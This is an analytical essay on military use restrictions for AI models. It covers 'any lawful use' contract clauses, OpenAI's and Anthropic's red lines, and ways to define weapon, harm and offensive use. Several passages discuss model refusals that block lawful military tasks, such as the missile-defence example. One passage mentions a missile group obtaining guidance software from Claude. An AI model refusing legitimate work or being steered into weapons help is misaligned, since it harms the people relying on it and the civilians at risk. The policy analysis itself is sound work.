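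OpenAI accepted the principle in February and published part of its wording. The department described its May agreements with eight firms, including Google and Microsoft, as being for "lawful operational use". This suggests that all eight accepted something close to the memo's standard, but the press description doesn't show what exceptions each company negotiated.

The best argument for allowing any lawful use is democratic accountability. Thayer wants the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people". Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, and a court-martial can punish an officer. None of them can remove an AI company's chief executive for deciding which kinds of raid an air force may plan with the company's AI. Someone who likes one company's limits may also not like the next company's, or those of the same company under a new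 owner.

Commanders also need to know what their tools will do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how an ordinary commercial supplier can unintentionally narrow a military's choices. The supplier can build refusals into the model, update it so that a task that worked in May fails in June, or withdraw access. If only the supplier can see the reasons for a refusal, the operator can't reconstruct what happened. Over time, staff may stop asking for things the model tends to refuse. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often suppliers have disrupted operations, but the possibility gives an officer planning a rescue good reason for concern.

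The "any lawful use" standard also appeals to drafters because it is short and doesn't require anyone to define a weapon. Military lawyers already know the law, officers train in it, and the same rule can apply to every supplier.

A lawful-use clause is short partly because it adds so little. An army must obey the law whether or not its software contract mentions it. The clause makes a breach of the law a breach of contract too, which may let the supplier end the contract, but it puts no new limit on what the army may do. The customer's own lawyers decide in the first instance what is lawful, often in secret. The clause also adds no specific rules where the law has none, as with autonomous weapons.

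In the same memo, the Department of War says it wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. It accepts "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do what people intend, because it considers moving too slowly a greater risk. That may be the right trade for drafting reports, but if a model helps aim weapons, a month leaves very little time to discover how it fails.

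### What OpenAI's wording does if policy changes

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a lawful-use contract and lists three red lines. One of them, stated without conditions, is that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract permits "all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore does not apply where none of these requires human control.

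The ban's scope therefore depends on what currently requires human control. No treaty on autonomous weapons requires it. Some lawyers argue that the general rules on proportionality and precautions imply it, but states have not agreed on that. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which is probably a weaker standard than control. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* made the same criticism soon after the contract appeared. The ban covers very few cases if "human control" is read strictly, and roughly what the directive already prohibits if the term means whatever human involvement the directive demands.

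Suppose the Pentagon issues a new directive that drops the paragraph on human judgment. If "Department policy" means the policy in force on the day of use, the ban shrinks as soon as the directive takes effect, and the department will have loosened the contract without OpenAI signing anything.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet the present standards even if the government later changes them. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about verification and testing, but not in the sentence that contains the ban. An unpublished clause might fix the date for the whole agreement, and OpenAI's public statement is at least evidence of what one party thought it was signing. Still, the department's lawyers could reasonably argue that the contract fixes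 the testing rules as of that date but lets the ban change with later policy.

Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the standard preserves less than it seems to, because the 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review and exempts some from it. Whether OpenAI is right also now matters in practice, because the White House ordered the directive's revision about three months after OpenAI signed.

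A ban on "autonomous weapons" can also leave a gap when the targeting software runs outside the weapon. Suppose a model on a remote server picks targets and assigns them to ordinary drones, which strike only what they are told to. On a conventional reading, no single drone is an autonomous weapon, so the customer could say the ban doesn't apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that selects targets and directs the force, because the lethal decision happens there. OpenAI relies partly on technical safeguards here, including a rule that its models run only in the cloud, but The Decoder objects that a server connection doesn't put a human in the chain of decisions.

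Two OpenAI employees defended the deal. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works there part-time, said the company meant its red lines and was not looking for loopholes. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that critics who distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts can't also believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. Her argument holds for a customer acting in bad faith, who could evade either contract. But most disputes are between people who read the same words differently, and an unconditional ban is easier to apply in those cases. A lawyer applying OpenAI's clause must check whether any law, regulation or policy requires human control. If the clause instead barred the model from choosing targets without a person's approval, whatever law or policy permits, the lawyer would only need to find out what the software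 does.

Unlike the weapons clause, the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract names the practice it prohibits. On 2 March the company announced added wording that bars deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, expressly including the use of personal data the government has bought. The new wording still refers to applicable laws and to intentional use, so it doesn't rule out every case.

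### The case for company limits

That amendment addresses a concern Anthropic had raised in arguing for limits. Amodei points out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and for years nobody had the staff to read them all, but a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argues that the practice is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. OpenAI lent this argument some support by adding a term on the practice after it had already accepted "all lawful purposes".

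For autonomous weapons, the objection is instead about reliability. Amodei argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them, and that a supplier should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. He does not oppose such weapons in principle and thinks they may prove critical to national defence. Suppliers have some authority on reliability because the company that trained a model has usually seen it fail more often, and in more ways, than any customer has.

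A drafter should keep these two reasons apart, because they justify limits that last for different lengths of time. Improvements in models don't weaken an objection to mass surveillance, and may strengthen it. But an objection based on reliability ought to lapse once the model is reliable, and models are improving quickly. A company that cites reliability should say what test result would persuade it to lift the limit. Otherwise the military may fairly suspect that reliability was never the real reason.

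If a company may turn down a whole contract, as Thayer says, it is not obvious why it may not turn down part of one. His best reply is that a military which has built its work around a model can't easily replace it when the supplier refuses. This is a strong objection to limits that a company invents or reinterprets after the contract begins, but a much weaker one to a short list that both sides read before signing, since the customer can then buy something else for the excluded tasks.

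The critics of supplier power suggest how to make this easier. Wei and Shu would keep commercial models as replaceable parts inside state-owned software, which would assign each task to a model, record what happened and require human approval before any action. They propose asking, before purchase, whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. CSIS similarly wants the American military to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot interrupt it. If a company refused a task, a military built this way would lose only that supplier for that task. Neither proposal requires every supplier to accept every lawful use, and the Pentagon has already begun to spread its work across several companies.

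American policy has nonetheless moved against company limits. The White House told agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their people depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though it allowed waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

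The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower than that. A model that refuses an order plainly prevents a use, but a customer's written promise not to build autonomous weapons gives the supplier no way to turn anything off, and one disagreement is hardly a repeated pattern. Still, a drafter who sells to American agencies should assume the government may read the memorandum as broadly as the law firm does.

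The weakness of company limits is that the company can change them, however they are worded. Google kept its ban on weapons for less than seven years. A customer can likewise weaken a lawful-use clause by revising its own policy, and the public has no vote in either case. Limits written into a signed contract last longer because both sides must agree to change them.

For most suppliers that want military customers, the best standard is probably a mixture of the law and company limits. The law can govern ordinary work, where it is well developed and the supplier has no special knowledge. Company limits can cover a few named tasks that the law doesn't address or that the model isn't good enough to do. Commanders can plan around this list, and the company has to be able to defend each item on it.

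### A lawful request and an unlawful one

A navy contractor might ask a model to write software that decides which of several approaching missiles a ship's automatic gun shoots first. A sailor watches the system and can stop it, but the missiles will arrive within seconds.

Using a model to write fire-control software for a ship's anti-missile gun is lawful, subject to a weapons review. The targets are missiles, so there is little risk to civilians beyond falling debris. Directive 3000.09 exempts such a weapon from senior review because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship. OpenAI's published contract language would not obviously prohibit the work, since the model would write the software, not direct the gun. Anthropic's public policy forbids the work because it explicitly lists fire control.

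The refusal would leave the ship's crew in greater danger. It is hard to justify by pointing to a gap in the law, or by wanting human judgment when nobody has time to exercise it. Concern about reliability is a better reason. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Anthropic could decide that the danger of such mistakes outweighs the benefit, or it could write an exception for missile defence. Under a lawful-use clause, the navy would decide whether to accept that danger.

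The opposite problem arises when an army planner gives a model a list of twelve buildings, with records of which vehicles visited each one, and asks it to rank them as likely command posts. The planner has also read a report that forty people are sheltering in the basement of the most likely building, but he leaves it out of his request. He then takes the ranking to his commander and recommends a strike that night without mentioning the families.

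If the expected deaths are excessive compared with the value of the command post, the strike is unlawful, and the planner has also ignored the duty to take precautions. The request doesn't show this, because an honest planner with no report about a basement would have sent the same list and received the same ranking. The supplier might never see a request made on a classified network, and if it did, it would need the report to know that anything was wrong.

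A lawful-use clause forbids this strike but gives the supplier no way to notice it. A company limit on ranking targets would stop the model from helping, because the supplier could recognise the task without judging whether the attack was lawful. It would also prevent the honest planner from using the model for this task, even though that planner might have used the ranking to rule out eleven buildings that nobody should hit.

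## Defining "weapon" for a general-purpose model

A rule against weapons work needs a definition of "weapon". Governments wrote most existing definitions for things that an inspector can weigh and measure, such as rifles, missiles and drums of chemicals. Code lacks the physical properties, such as calibre and range, that these definitions rely on.

A drafter can define a weapon by listing it, by what its maker designed it for, by what its holder intends to do with it, by the effects it can produce, or by the function it performs, but all five approaches are difficult to apply to software.

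### Lists

*§ 121.1 The United States Munitions List*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists the military goods, services and information that need State Department approval before export. Its entries can be very exact. A flamethrower, for example, is listed if its effective range is at least 20 metres. Missile seekers (the sensors that find the target), fire-control systems and bomb sights also have their own entries. An engineer can often tell from a specification whether a product is listed, without asking what anyone intends to do with it.

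The drawback is that somebody has to keep the list up to date. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) removed items that "no longer warrant inclusion" and added others. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, counted changes in 15 of the 21 categories. One entry now covers uncrewed underwater vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate alone for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025) pointed out that this change brought in large vehicles used for ocean research and by the oil and gas industry. A year later the department narrowed its controls on some underwater vehicles, according to the trade-law blog that published Wise, Leonard and Schlegel's *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR*.

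A new kind of weapon is not on the list until an official adds it. Under eCFR's *§ 120.3 Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, officials can put an unlisted item in a holding category if it gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A manufacturer in doubt can ask for a ruling. eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* provides for a preliminary response within ten working days, but an AI model has to respond to a request in seconds.

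The list is also a poor guide to what counts as a weapon, because the government wrote it to protect military advantages. It includes body armour, some helmets and refuelling aircraft, but leaves out most ordinary pistols and hunting rifles, which the Commerce Department controls. A company that copied the list into its usage policy would have to refuse help with a soldier's helmet but could help design a pistol. A list works better as a set of examples under a broader definition, so that an unlisted item can still count as a weapon.

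### What the maker designed it for

The purpose tests in company policies work well for a torpedo, which has no other use, but badly for a hobby drone that a soldier has fitted with a grenade. The drone's maker designed it to take photographs, and its motors, camera and autopilot are unchanged.

One solution is to treat fitting the grenade to the drone as a new act of design. The Munitions List has a simpler one. It covers aircraft that "are armed" as well as aircraft specially designed to deliver munitions, so a drone carrying the grenade qualifies whatever its maker intended.

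Neither solution helps much with code. A program that opens a latch when a drone reaches a chosen point could drop a parcel, a bag of seed or a grenade, and only the user who asked the model for it knows which.

### The American test for "specially designed" parts

American export officials faced a similar problem with parts. A bolt or camera can go into a fighter jet or an airliner, and a list can't name every part. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) used a purpose test that covered articles "specifically designed, developed, configured, adapted, or modified for a military application", with some allowance for civilian uses and equivalents. According to the National Law Review, the standard covered any item modified for a military product, even minimally.

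The current test first covers a broad range of items and then excludes many of them. An exporter applies it in three steps.

1. **Look for an entry that names the item.** If the entry doesn't contain the words "specially designed", the item is on the list and the exporter can stop there.
2. **If the entry does contain those words, apply the catch.** Under eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, an item meets it in either of two ways. Its development may have given it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the entry controls. Or it may simply be a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with an article on the list.
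3. **Check the releases.** A part or piece of software escapes if any one of these is true:
   - officials have already ruled that it belongs under the Commerce Department's rules
   - it is a screw, spring, washer, wire or similar item
   - it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item used in an unlisted product that is or was in production
   - its developer knew during development that it would go into both listed and unlisted products
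   - its developer made it for general use, without a particular product or type of product in mind

The last two releases require documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts.

A firm might make a small module with an infrared camera and software that recognises objects on the ground. Manufacturers of crop-spraying drones could buy it to find diseased plants, and a missile maker could buy it to find targets.

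At the first step, the exporter finds an entry for multispectral imaging systems that automatically identify military targets. If the missile maker orders a multispectral version already trained to recognise tanks, the entry probably covers it. No release applies, because the entry doesn't contain the words "specially designed".

Suppose instead that the firm sells the module without military training data, and the missile maker trains it. Another entry covers infrared cameras "specially designed" for articles on the list. Missiles are on the list, and the module is a component for use in a missile, so it meets the catch at the second step.

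The third step depends on the module's history. If farmers were already flying unlisted drones with an identical module, the third release takes it off the list. If the firm planned from the outset to sell to both farmers and missile makers, the fourth release does, provided the firm kept documents to prove it. The fifth release probably doesn't apply, because the firm had a type of product in mind. A faster, tougher version developed only for the missile qualifies for none of the last three releases and stays on the list.

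A module released from one "specially designed" definition may still need a licence. The Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) explains in its *Specially Designed FAQs* that an exporter may have to apply such a definition up to three times, once for the Munitions List and twice under Commerce's rules.

This test handles shared parts much better than a bare purpose test does. But a company that wants to stay out of missile work shouldn't copy all of it, because the fourth release lets a firm develop a camera for missiles from the start, as long as it also develops it for farmers. That is reasonable in export law, which has to leave room for civilian trade, but the camera can still go into a missile. The definition of knowledge is the most useful part for an AI company. Under it, a supplier that saw strong signs of missile work in its traffic and chose not to look further would count as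 knowing about it.

### What the holder means to do with it

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The definition, published by the treaty's implementing body, the OPCW, counts a chemical as toxic if its action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

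The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against toxic chemicals. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity. A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, and an air force can use hydrazine, a poisonous rocket fuel.

*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's treaty authority, NACWC, explains that the condition on types and quantities is an objective check against abuse of the intent test. Anyone can falsely claim to be making pesticide, but the claim would be hard to support for a small farm with forty tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor.

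The criterion also avoids the main weakness of a list, because it already covers poisons that haven't been invented yet. The treaty does list chemicals, but inspectors use the lists to decide what to verify, and a chemical can be a weapon without being listed. The treaty treats intent in almost the opposite way to American export law, under which the planned use of an item after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether it is a defence article.

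An AI company would struggle to apply the criterion to everything its model produces, because almost any skill can contribute to harm in some setting, whereas most chemicals aren't toxic enough to be a concern. If every useful answer counted as a weapon until the user showed a permitted purpose, people would have to justify even routine requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

Code also has no meaningful quantity, since one copy of a guidance program can serve one missile or ten thousand. The nearest substitute is probably the amount of detail requested. A student of control engineering may need a working example, but has little reason to ask for settings matched to a particular missile with several different warheads. A company can check whether the detail fits the stated purpose, though this is weaker evidence than a forty-tonne stockpile.

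### What effects it can produce

*The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, defines weaponisation by its effects. The paper argues against government controls that judge a model's danger by the computing power behind it. For example, Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and runs them on modest chips. The paper also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

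Under one definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to produce any of these effects. Materially facilitating them also counts, which means reducing the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs. The capability test applies whatever the developer intended, because intent is hard to prove and proof may come too late.

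The phrase about asymmetric advantage covers much more than weapons. Gupta and Reddie explicitly apply it to logistics, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare, but they exclude routine commercial efficiencies and want to cover only what could plausibly change the outcome of a war.

A program that schedules an army's supply lorries saves some fuel in a quiet year, which is a routine efficiency. In a war, the same program might keep a small army's guns firing while a larger enemy runs short of shells, which would be an asymmetric advantage under the definition. Nobody writing the program could have known which would happen. Because the definition describes asymmetric advantage as what lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one, the program might even be a weapon for one side and not the other. A company that adopted this definition would come close to banning all military use.

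The definition covers a model only if its harmful effect is immediate or achievable with low-resource modifications. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining or redesign to identify military targets falls outside it, even though the model has some military potential. This limit is a sensible reply to the complaint that anything can become a weapon, because it depends on how much work remains.

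The reply works best for specialised systems. How much retraining counts as substantial is open to argument, and the answer will change as retraining gets cheaper. A general-purpose model often needs no retraining. The missile group in Yemen got guidance software from Claude by asking for it, which suggests that the whole model meets the capability test, even when it is doing routine office work. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a large model in benign use if it had no credible misuse scenarios, but a leading model nearly always has some.

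The definition was meant for regulators, who have to classify systems, whereas applying a use restriction means classifying requests. Material facilitation is the most useful idea for this, because a reviewer can estimate from a single answer how much skill, time or money it would save an attacker.

### What function it performs

The remaining approach restricts only the parts of an object that perform a weapon function, which means aiming, releasing, guiding or setting off lethal or destructive force. When the hobby drone carries a grenade, the latch and the program that opens it perform a weapon function, but the motors and battery don't. Supply scheduling stays outside the definition even if it determines the outcome of a war.

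Defining a weapon by its function suits software because a reviewer can often work out what code does when it runs. The Munitions List is flawed as a definition, but it supplies much of the vocabulary, including fire control, guidance, seekers, arming and fuzing. A drafter can borrow these terms without also covering the list's non-weapon items, such as helmets.

Some functions are ambiguous until they are in a particular machine. Steering towards a set of coordinates is guidance in a missile and navigation in a tractor, so the rule has to cover functions "in or for a weapon". The reviewer must then ask about purpose again, but only for a limited set of requests, such as those about steering, release and tracking.

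A strict functional rule also leaves gaps. A chemist who mixes an explosive doesn't aim, release, guide or set off anything, so explosives need their own clause. An engineer could also design a missile's engine and body without working on its weapon function, and many people would find it absurd to allow that. Lucy Suchman's objection to OpenAI's policy, that a weapon works only as part of a larger system, is especially strong here.

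The definition of a weapon should probably depend on whether the object has another use. A missile, bomb or torpedo exists only to destroy something, so the rule can cover all of it, including the engine. A ship, lorry or drone has other uses, so the rule should cover only its weapon functions. This combined definition seems the most workable one available for conventional arms, because a reviewer can usually apply it by reading the request.

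### Why mass-casualty weapons get the firmest line

Companies usually have stricter rules for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than for conventional arms. Anthropic's ban on them, for example, covers more activities than its ban on conventional arms. The obvious reason is that a single successful attack could kill a great many people. For biological and chemical weapons, another reason is that treaties ban them.

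The kind of help a model provides also matters. A state that builds artillery already employs engineers, so a model mostly saves them time. An amateur who wants to spread a disease may lack little besides expertise, so the same help could turn a failure into a success. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models could do this, but a company would be reckless to wait for proof.

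These reasons don't apply equally to every weapon. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply, so written advice is less help to someone trying to build one. The case for including nuclear weapons therefore depends more on how much harm one would do than on how likely a model is to enable someone to build it. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material, would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear one.

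The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach also works better here than for software in general, because the subject is narrow enough for a company to refuse requests by default and make exceptions for protective and medical work. Relying only on a list of banned compounds would be dangerous. Gupta and Reddie cite research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them missing from regulators' watchlists. The treaty's definition would cover any toxic compound among them that someone wanted to use as a weapon.

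The burden of these restrictions falls mainly on legitimate scientists. Vaccine researchers study what makes a virus dangerous, and doctors need to know how nerve agents affect the body. Gupta and Reddie distinguish between knowing hazardous facts and being able to carry out a procedure. They note that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge in models, mainly measures knowledge of facts. A company can use the same distinction to let its model explain how an antidote works but not help anyone make the poison. The model will still refuse some legitimate requests, but the restrictions are worth it for these weapons.

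### When a model or its code becomes part of a weapon

A model can contribute to a weapon as a tool used to make it or as a component of it. If the model writes a missile's guidance program and has no further role, the program is part of the missile but the model is not, just as a human programmer would not be. If the missile's flight computer calls the model to choose a course, the model is also a component. A practical test is whether disconnecting the model would leave the weapon unable to aim, steer or fire as intended. If so, the model is part of the weapon.

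The Munitions List makes a similar distinction for programmable chips, covering certain chips programmed for listed military articles but not blank ones. A general-purpose model is in some ways like the blank chip, and instructions, extra training or a connection to a weapon's controls can act as the programming. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a blank chip, can already do a great deal before anyone customises it.

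Export controls can apply to code before anyone installs it in a weapon. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers software "directly related" to a defence article, as well as the blueprints and instructions needed to make or repair one. University of Washington's *Software* includes algorithms and logic flow in the export-control definition of software, so a model that described a seeker's tracking method in plain English might still fall under the rule. General scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities are exempt, so a model can explain how feedback control works.

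The hardest case is code written for a harmless purpose and later used in a weapon. Suppose a student asks a model for a filter that removes noise from a motion sensor, and publishes the result. Two years later, a missile engineer copies it into a guidance system. The filter is now part of a weapon, but neither the student nor the AI company did weapons work, because nobody had a weapon in mind when the model wrote it. If the engineer then asks the model to help adapt the filter to the missile, that request is weapons work, even if only one line of code has to change.

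## Why "harm" and "offensive use" are hard to define

Many use restrictions also rely on broader words than "weapon". OpenAI explained its 2024 policy with the principle "Don't harm others", and governments often justify military work by calling it defensive. "Harm" and "offensive" each have several ordinary meanings, so the same work can count as harmful or offensive under one meaning but not under another. A drafter who uses either word without defining it leaves whoever applies the rule to choose the meaning.

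### Four meanings of "harm"

"Harm" can mean harm to anyone, which includes the death of an enemy soldier in battle, or only unlawful harm, which excludes that death if the attack was legal. It can also mean expected harm, which is the damage something would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. Net harm compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

Google alone has used three of these. Its 2018 pledge against technology meant to injure people covered harm to anyone, its prohibited-use policy mainly covers illegal activity, and its 2025 principles call for weighing benefits against risks, which is close to measuring net harm.

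The table shows how a ban on "harm" would apply to three kinds of military work under each meaning.

| Work | Harm to anyone | Unlawful harm | Expected harm | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence interceptor | Mostly allowed, since the target carries no people | Allowed | Allowed if debris and mistakes are rare | Allowed, unless the shield encourages its owner to start a war |
| Missiles held as a deterrent | Banned | Allowed if the plans for using them are lawful | Depends on the chance of war | Depends on how far they reduce that chance |
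| More accurate bomb | Banned | Allowed for lawful strikes | Depends on deaths per strike and the number of strikes | Depends on which strikes would have happened anyway |

Suppose a small country buys missiles to discourage a larger neighbour from invading. With the missiles, the chance of war is 1% a year, and a war would kill 30,000 people, 10,000 of them through the missiles. The missiles' own expected harm is therefore 100 deaths a year. Without them, a war would kill only 20,000 people, but the chance of one would be 3% a year. On net, then, the missiles reduce expected deaths from 600 a year to 300. If the chance of war without them were below 1.5%, they would increase expected deaths instead, and nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely.

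The accurate bomb raises a similar problem. Suppose it kills two bystanders per strike, where an older bomb killed ten. Over ten strikes, the deaths fall from 100 to 20. But a commander who trusts the new bomb may approve strikes in crowded streets that he would once have ruled out. If he approves sixty strikes instead of ten, the new bomb kills 120 bystanders, more than the older bomb would have killed in the original ten.

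Net harm is probably what most people care about, but a request for guidance code doesn't include the numbers needed to estimate it. A company can consider net harm when it decides which rules to write, but reviewers need rules they can apply without predicting how a war will go.

### Four meanings of "offensive"

"Offensive" can refer to what a device is able to do (the technical sense), what a force is doing in a particular fight (the tactical sense), or what that force is fighting for (the strategic sense). In the legal sense, the offensive side is the one that attacked first.

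In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region. This was a tactical offensive, but strategically Ukraine was still fighting to keep its own territory, and legally it was defending itself, because Russia had invaded. The equipment was not clearly offensive or defensive in a technical sense, since the armoured vehicles that carried troops across the border could also have been used to hold a line behind it.

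Weapons can change roles just as easily. The US Navy's SM-6 missile protects ships by shooting down aircraft and incoming missiles, but in a 2016 test one sank a retired frigate.

The legal sense is also hard to apply. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, but governments dispute who attacked whom, and Russia claimed self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Humanitarian law does not help, because Additional Protocol I counts any violence against the enemy as an attack, even when the side using it is defending itself. Under that definition, a soldier who fires at the enemy to defend his own trench is carrying out an attack.

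### Can anyone sort weapons into offensive and defensive?

Diplomats tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones at disarmament conferences between the world wars, hoping to ban those that made invasion possible. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, objected that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they may arm too. He argued that the dilemma would nearly disappear if the weapons that protect territory were no use for taking it. A peaceful country could then buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours could see that it had done so.

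Jervis accepted that no simple definition would separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles to cover its attack on Israel in 1973, even though such missiles seem defensive because they are used only when enemy aircraft arrive. He still thought people could often judge whether a weapon was more useful for attack or defence. Fixed forts can't be used to invade, and heavy mobile guns are especially valuable to an invader because they destroy forts.

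He also noticed that nuclear weapons reverse the usual answer. If two countries are safe only because each could destroy the other in retaliation, a system that protects one country's cities removes the other's protection, so buying an interceptor can be more threatening than buying an offensive weapon.

In a 1984 literature review, Jack Levy found that scholars used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things. Some meant how easily armies could take territory, and others meant the features of particular weapons, the relative resources needed for attack and defence, or the advantage of striking first. He concluded that the idea was too vague to be much use in theoretical analysis.

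In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber used the histories of railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons to challenge the belief that some inventions favour attackers and others favour defenders. A common version of that belief was that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, summarises Lieber's reply that defenders also need mobility, to reinforce weak points and counterattack, and attackers also need firepower, to break through before reinforcements arrive.

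The idea still has defenders. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but proposed that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that they have several theories about different things. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued that analysts can measure the balance even when they can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. One common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. That may help a government plan its forces, but it doesn't show whether a piece of code is offensive or defensive.

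Shiping Tang's reply, as Blagden reports it, is more useful to a drafter because it distinguishes weapons from posture, which is roughly how a force is organised and what it prepares to do. A tank may be neither offensive nor defensive, but a plan to drive 500 tanks to a foreign capital is plainly offensive. Blagden doubts that posture reliably reveals intentions, because an aggressor can look peaceful and later attack with the same forces. Tang's distinction still suggests that the word "offensive" can be meaningful in a rule about plans but means very little in a rule about components.

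The same confusion has spread to computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists meanings that include damage, vulnerability, coercion and difficulty, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that automated break-in testing helps both defenders and attackers. A Pentagon official has gone further, denying any distinction between offensive and defensive uses. The scholarship supports the weaker claim that a single tool often can't be classified as offensive or defensive, although what someone plans to do with it can be.

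### Biological defence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, depends on this distinction. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), member states may make or keep germs and toxins only if "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the kind and the amount. Work on vaccines and detectors is therefore legal. But to protect people from a weapon, researchers need to know what it does, and one way to learn that is to make the weapon.

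On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that did this, planned to, or came close. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, describes them:

- **Project Jefferson:** the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.
- **Project Clear Vision:** the contractor Battelle, working for the CIA, rebuilt and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs.
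- **Project Bacchus:** the Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a mock germ factory from commercial equipment, to see whether someone else could mass-produce anthrax that way. It used only simulants, which are microbes that stand in for the dangerous ones.

Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, defended the work the same day in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). She said that nobody in the American government had made the anthrax strain yet, but that the department planned to proceed, with further legal reviews and briefings to Congress. She argued that the convention allows "purely defensive" work with small quantities. When a reporter asked how much anthrax that meant, she promised to look for a better definition. The paragraph on germs and toxins gives no figure.

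The argument for Project Jefferson is strong. Researchers can't test a vaccine against a strain without a sample of it, and Russia had not supplied one despite American requests that began in 1997.

Tucker's main objection is that other countries can't see a government's intentions. They see it making a deadlier germ in secret, and may start similar work in case its intentions are bad or change later. He thinks if Iran had run the same projects, the US government would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty. He also worried that trusted insiders could steal what the laboratories made. The FBI later concluded that an Army biodefence researcher, Bruce Ivins, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, though he died before any trial. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* goes further, concluding that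 such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

Clear Vision was harder to justify because the convention separately bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work. Rosenberg (2003) reports in *Defending Against Biodefence* that CIA lawyers nevertheless approved the bomblets, and that officials pointed out the devices had no fuses. Rosenberg also doubts that the tests helped anyone defend against a bomblet, since defenders should assume the worst about it anyway.

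The legal dispute is over the words "designed to", which also cause problems in company policies. The convention allows a bomblet built for a defensive test if the words refer to the maker's intention, but bans it if they refer to what the object is suited to do. A group of non-governmental organisations took the stricter view in a draft code of conduct that Rosenberg reprints. They reasoned that a country under pressure in a war might use any weapons it had, regardless of why it built them.

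### Why better wording only helps so much

Examining the bomblet can't settle that argument, because its purpose depends on its builders' plans. The same is true of an AI model's output. Instructions for making a germ resist a vaccine are identical whether the reader wants to improve the vaccine or defeat it.

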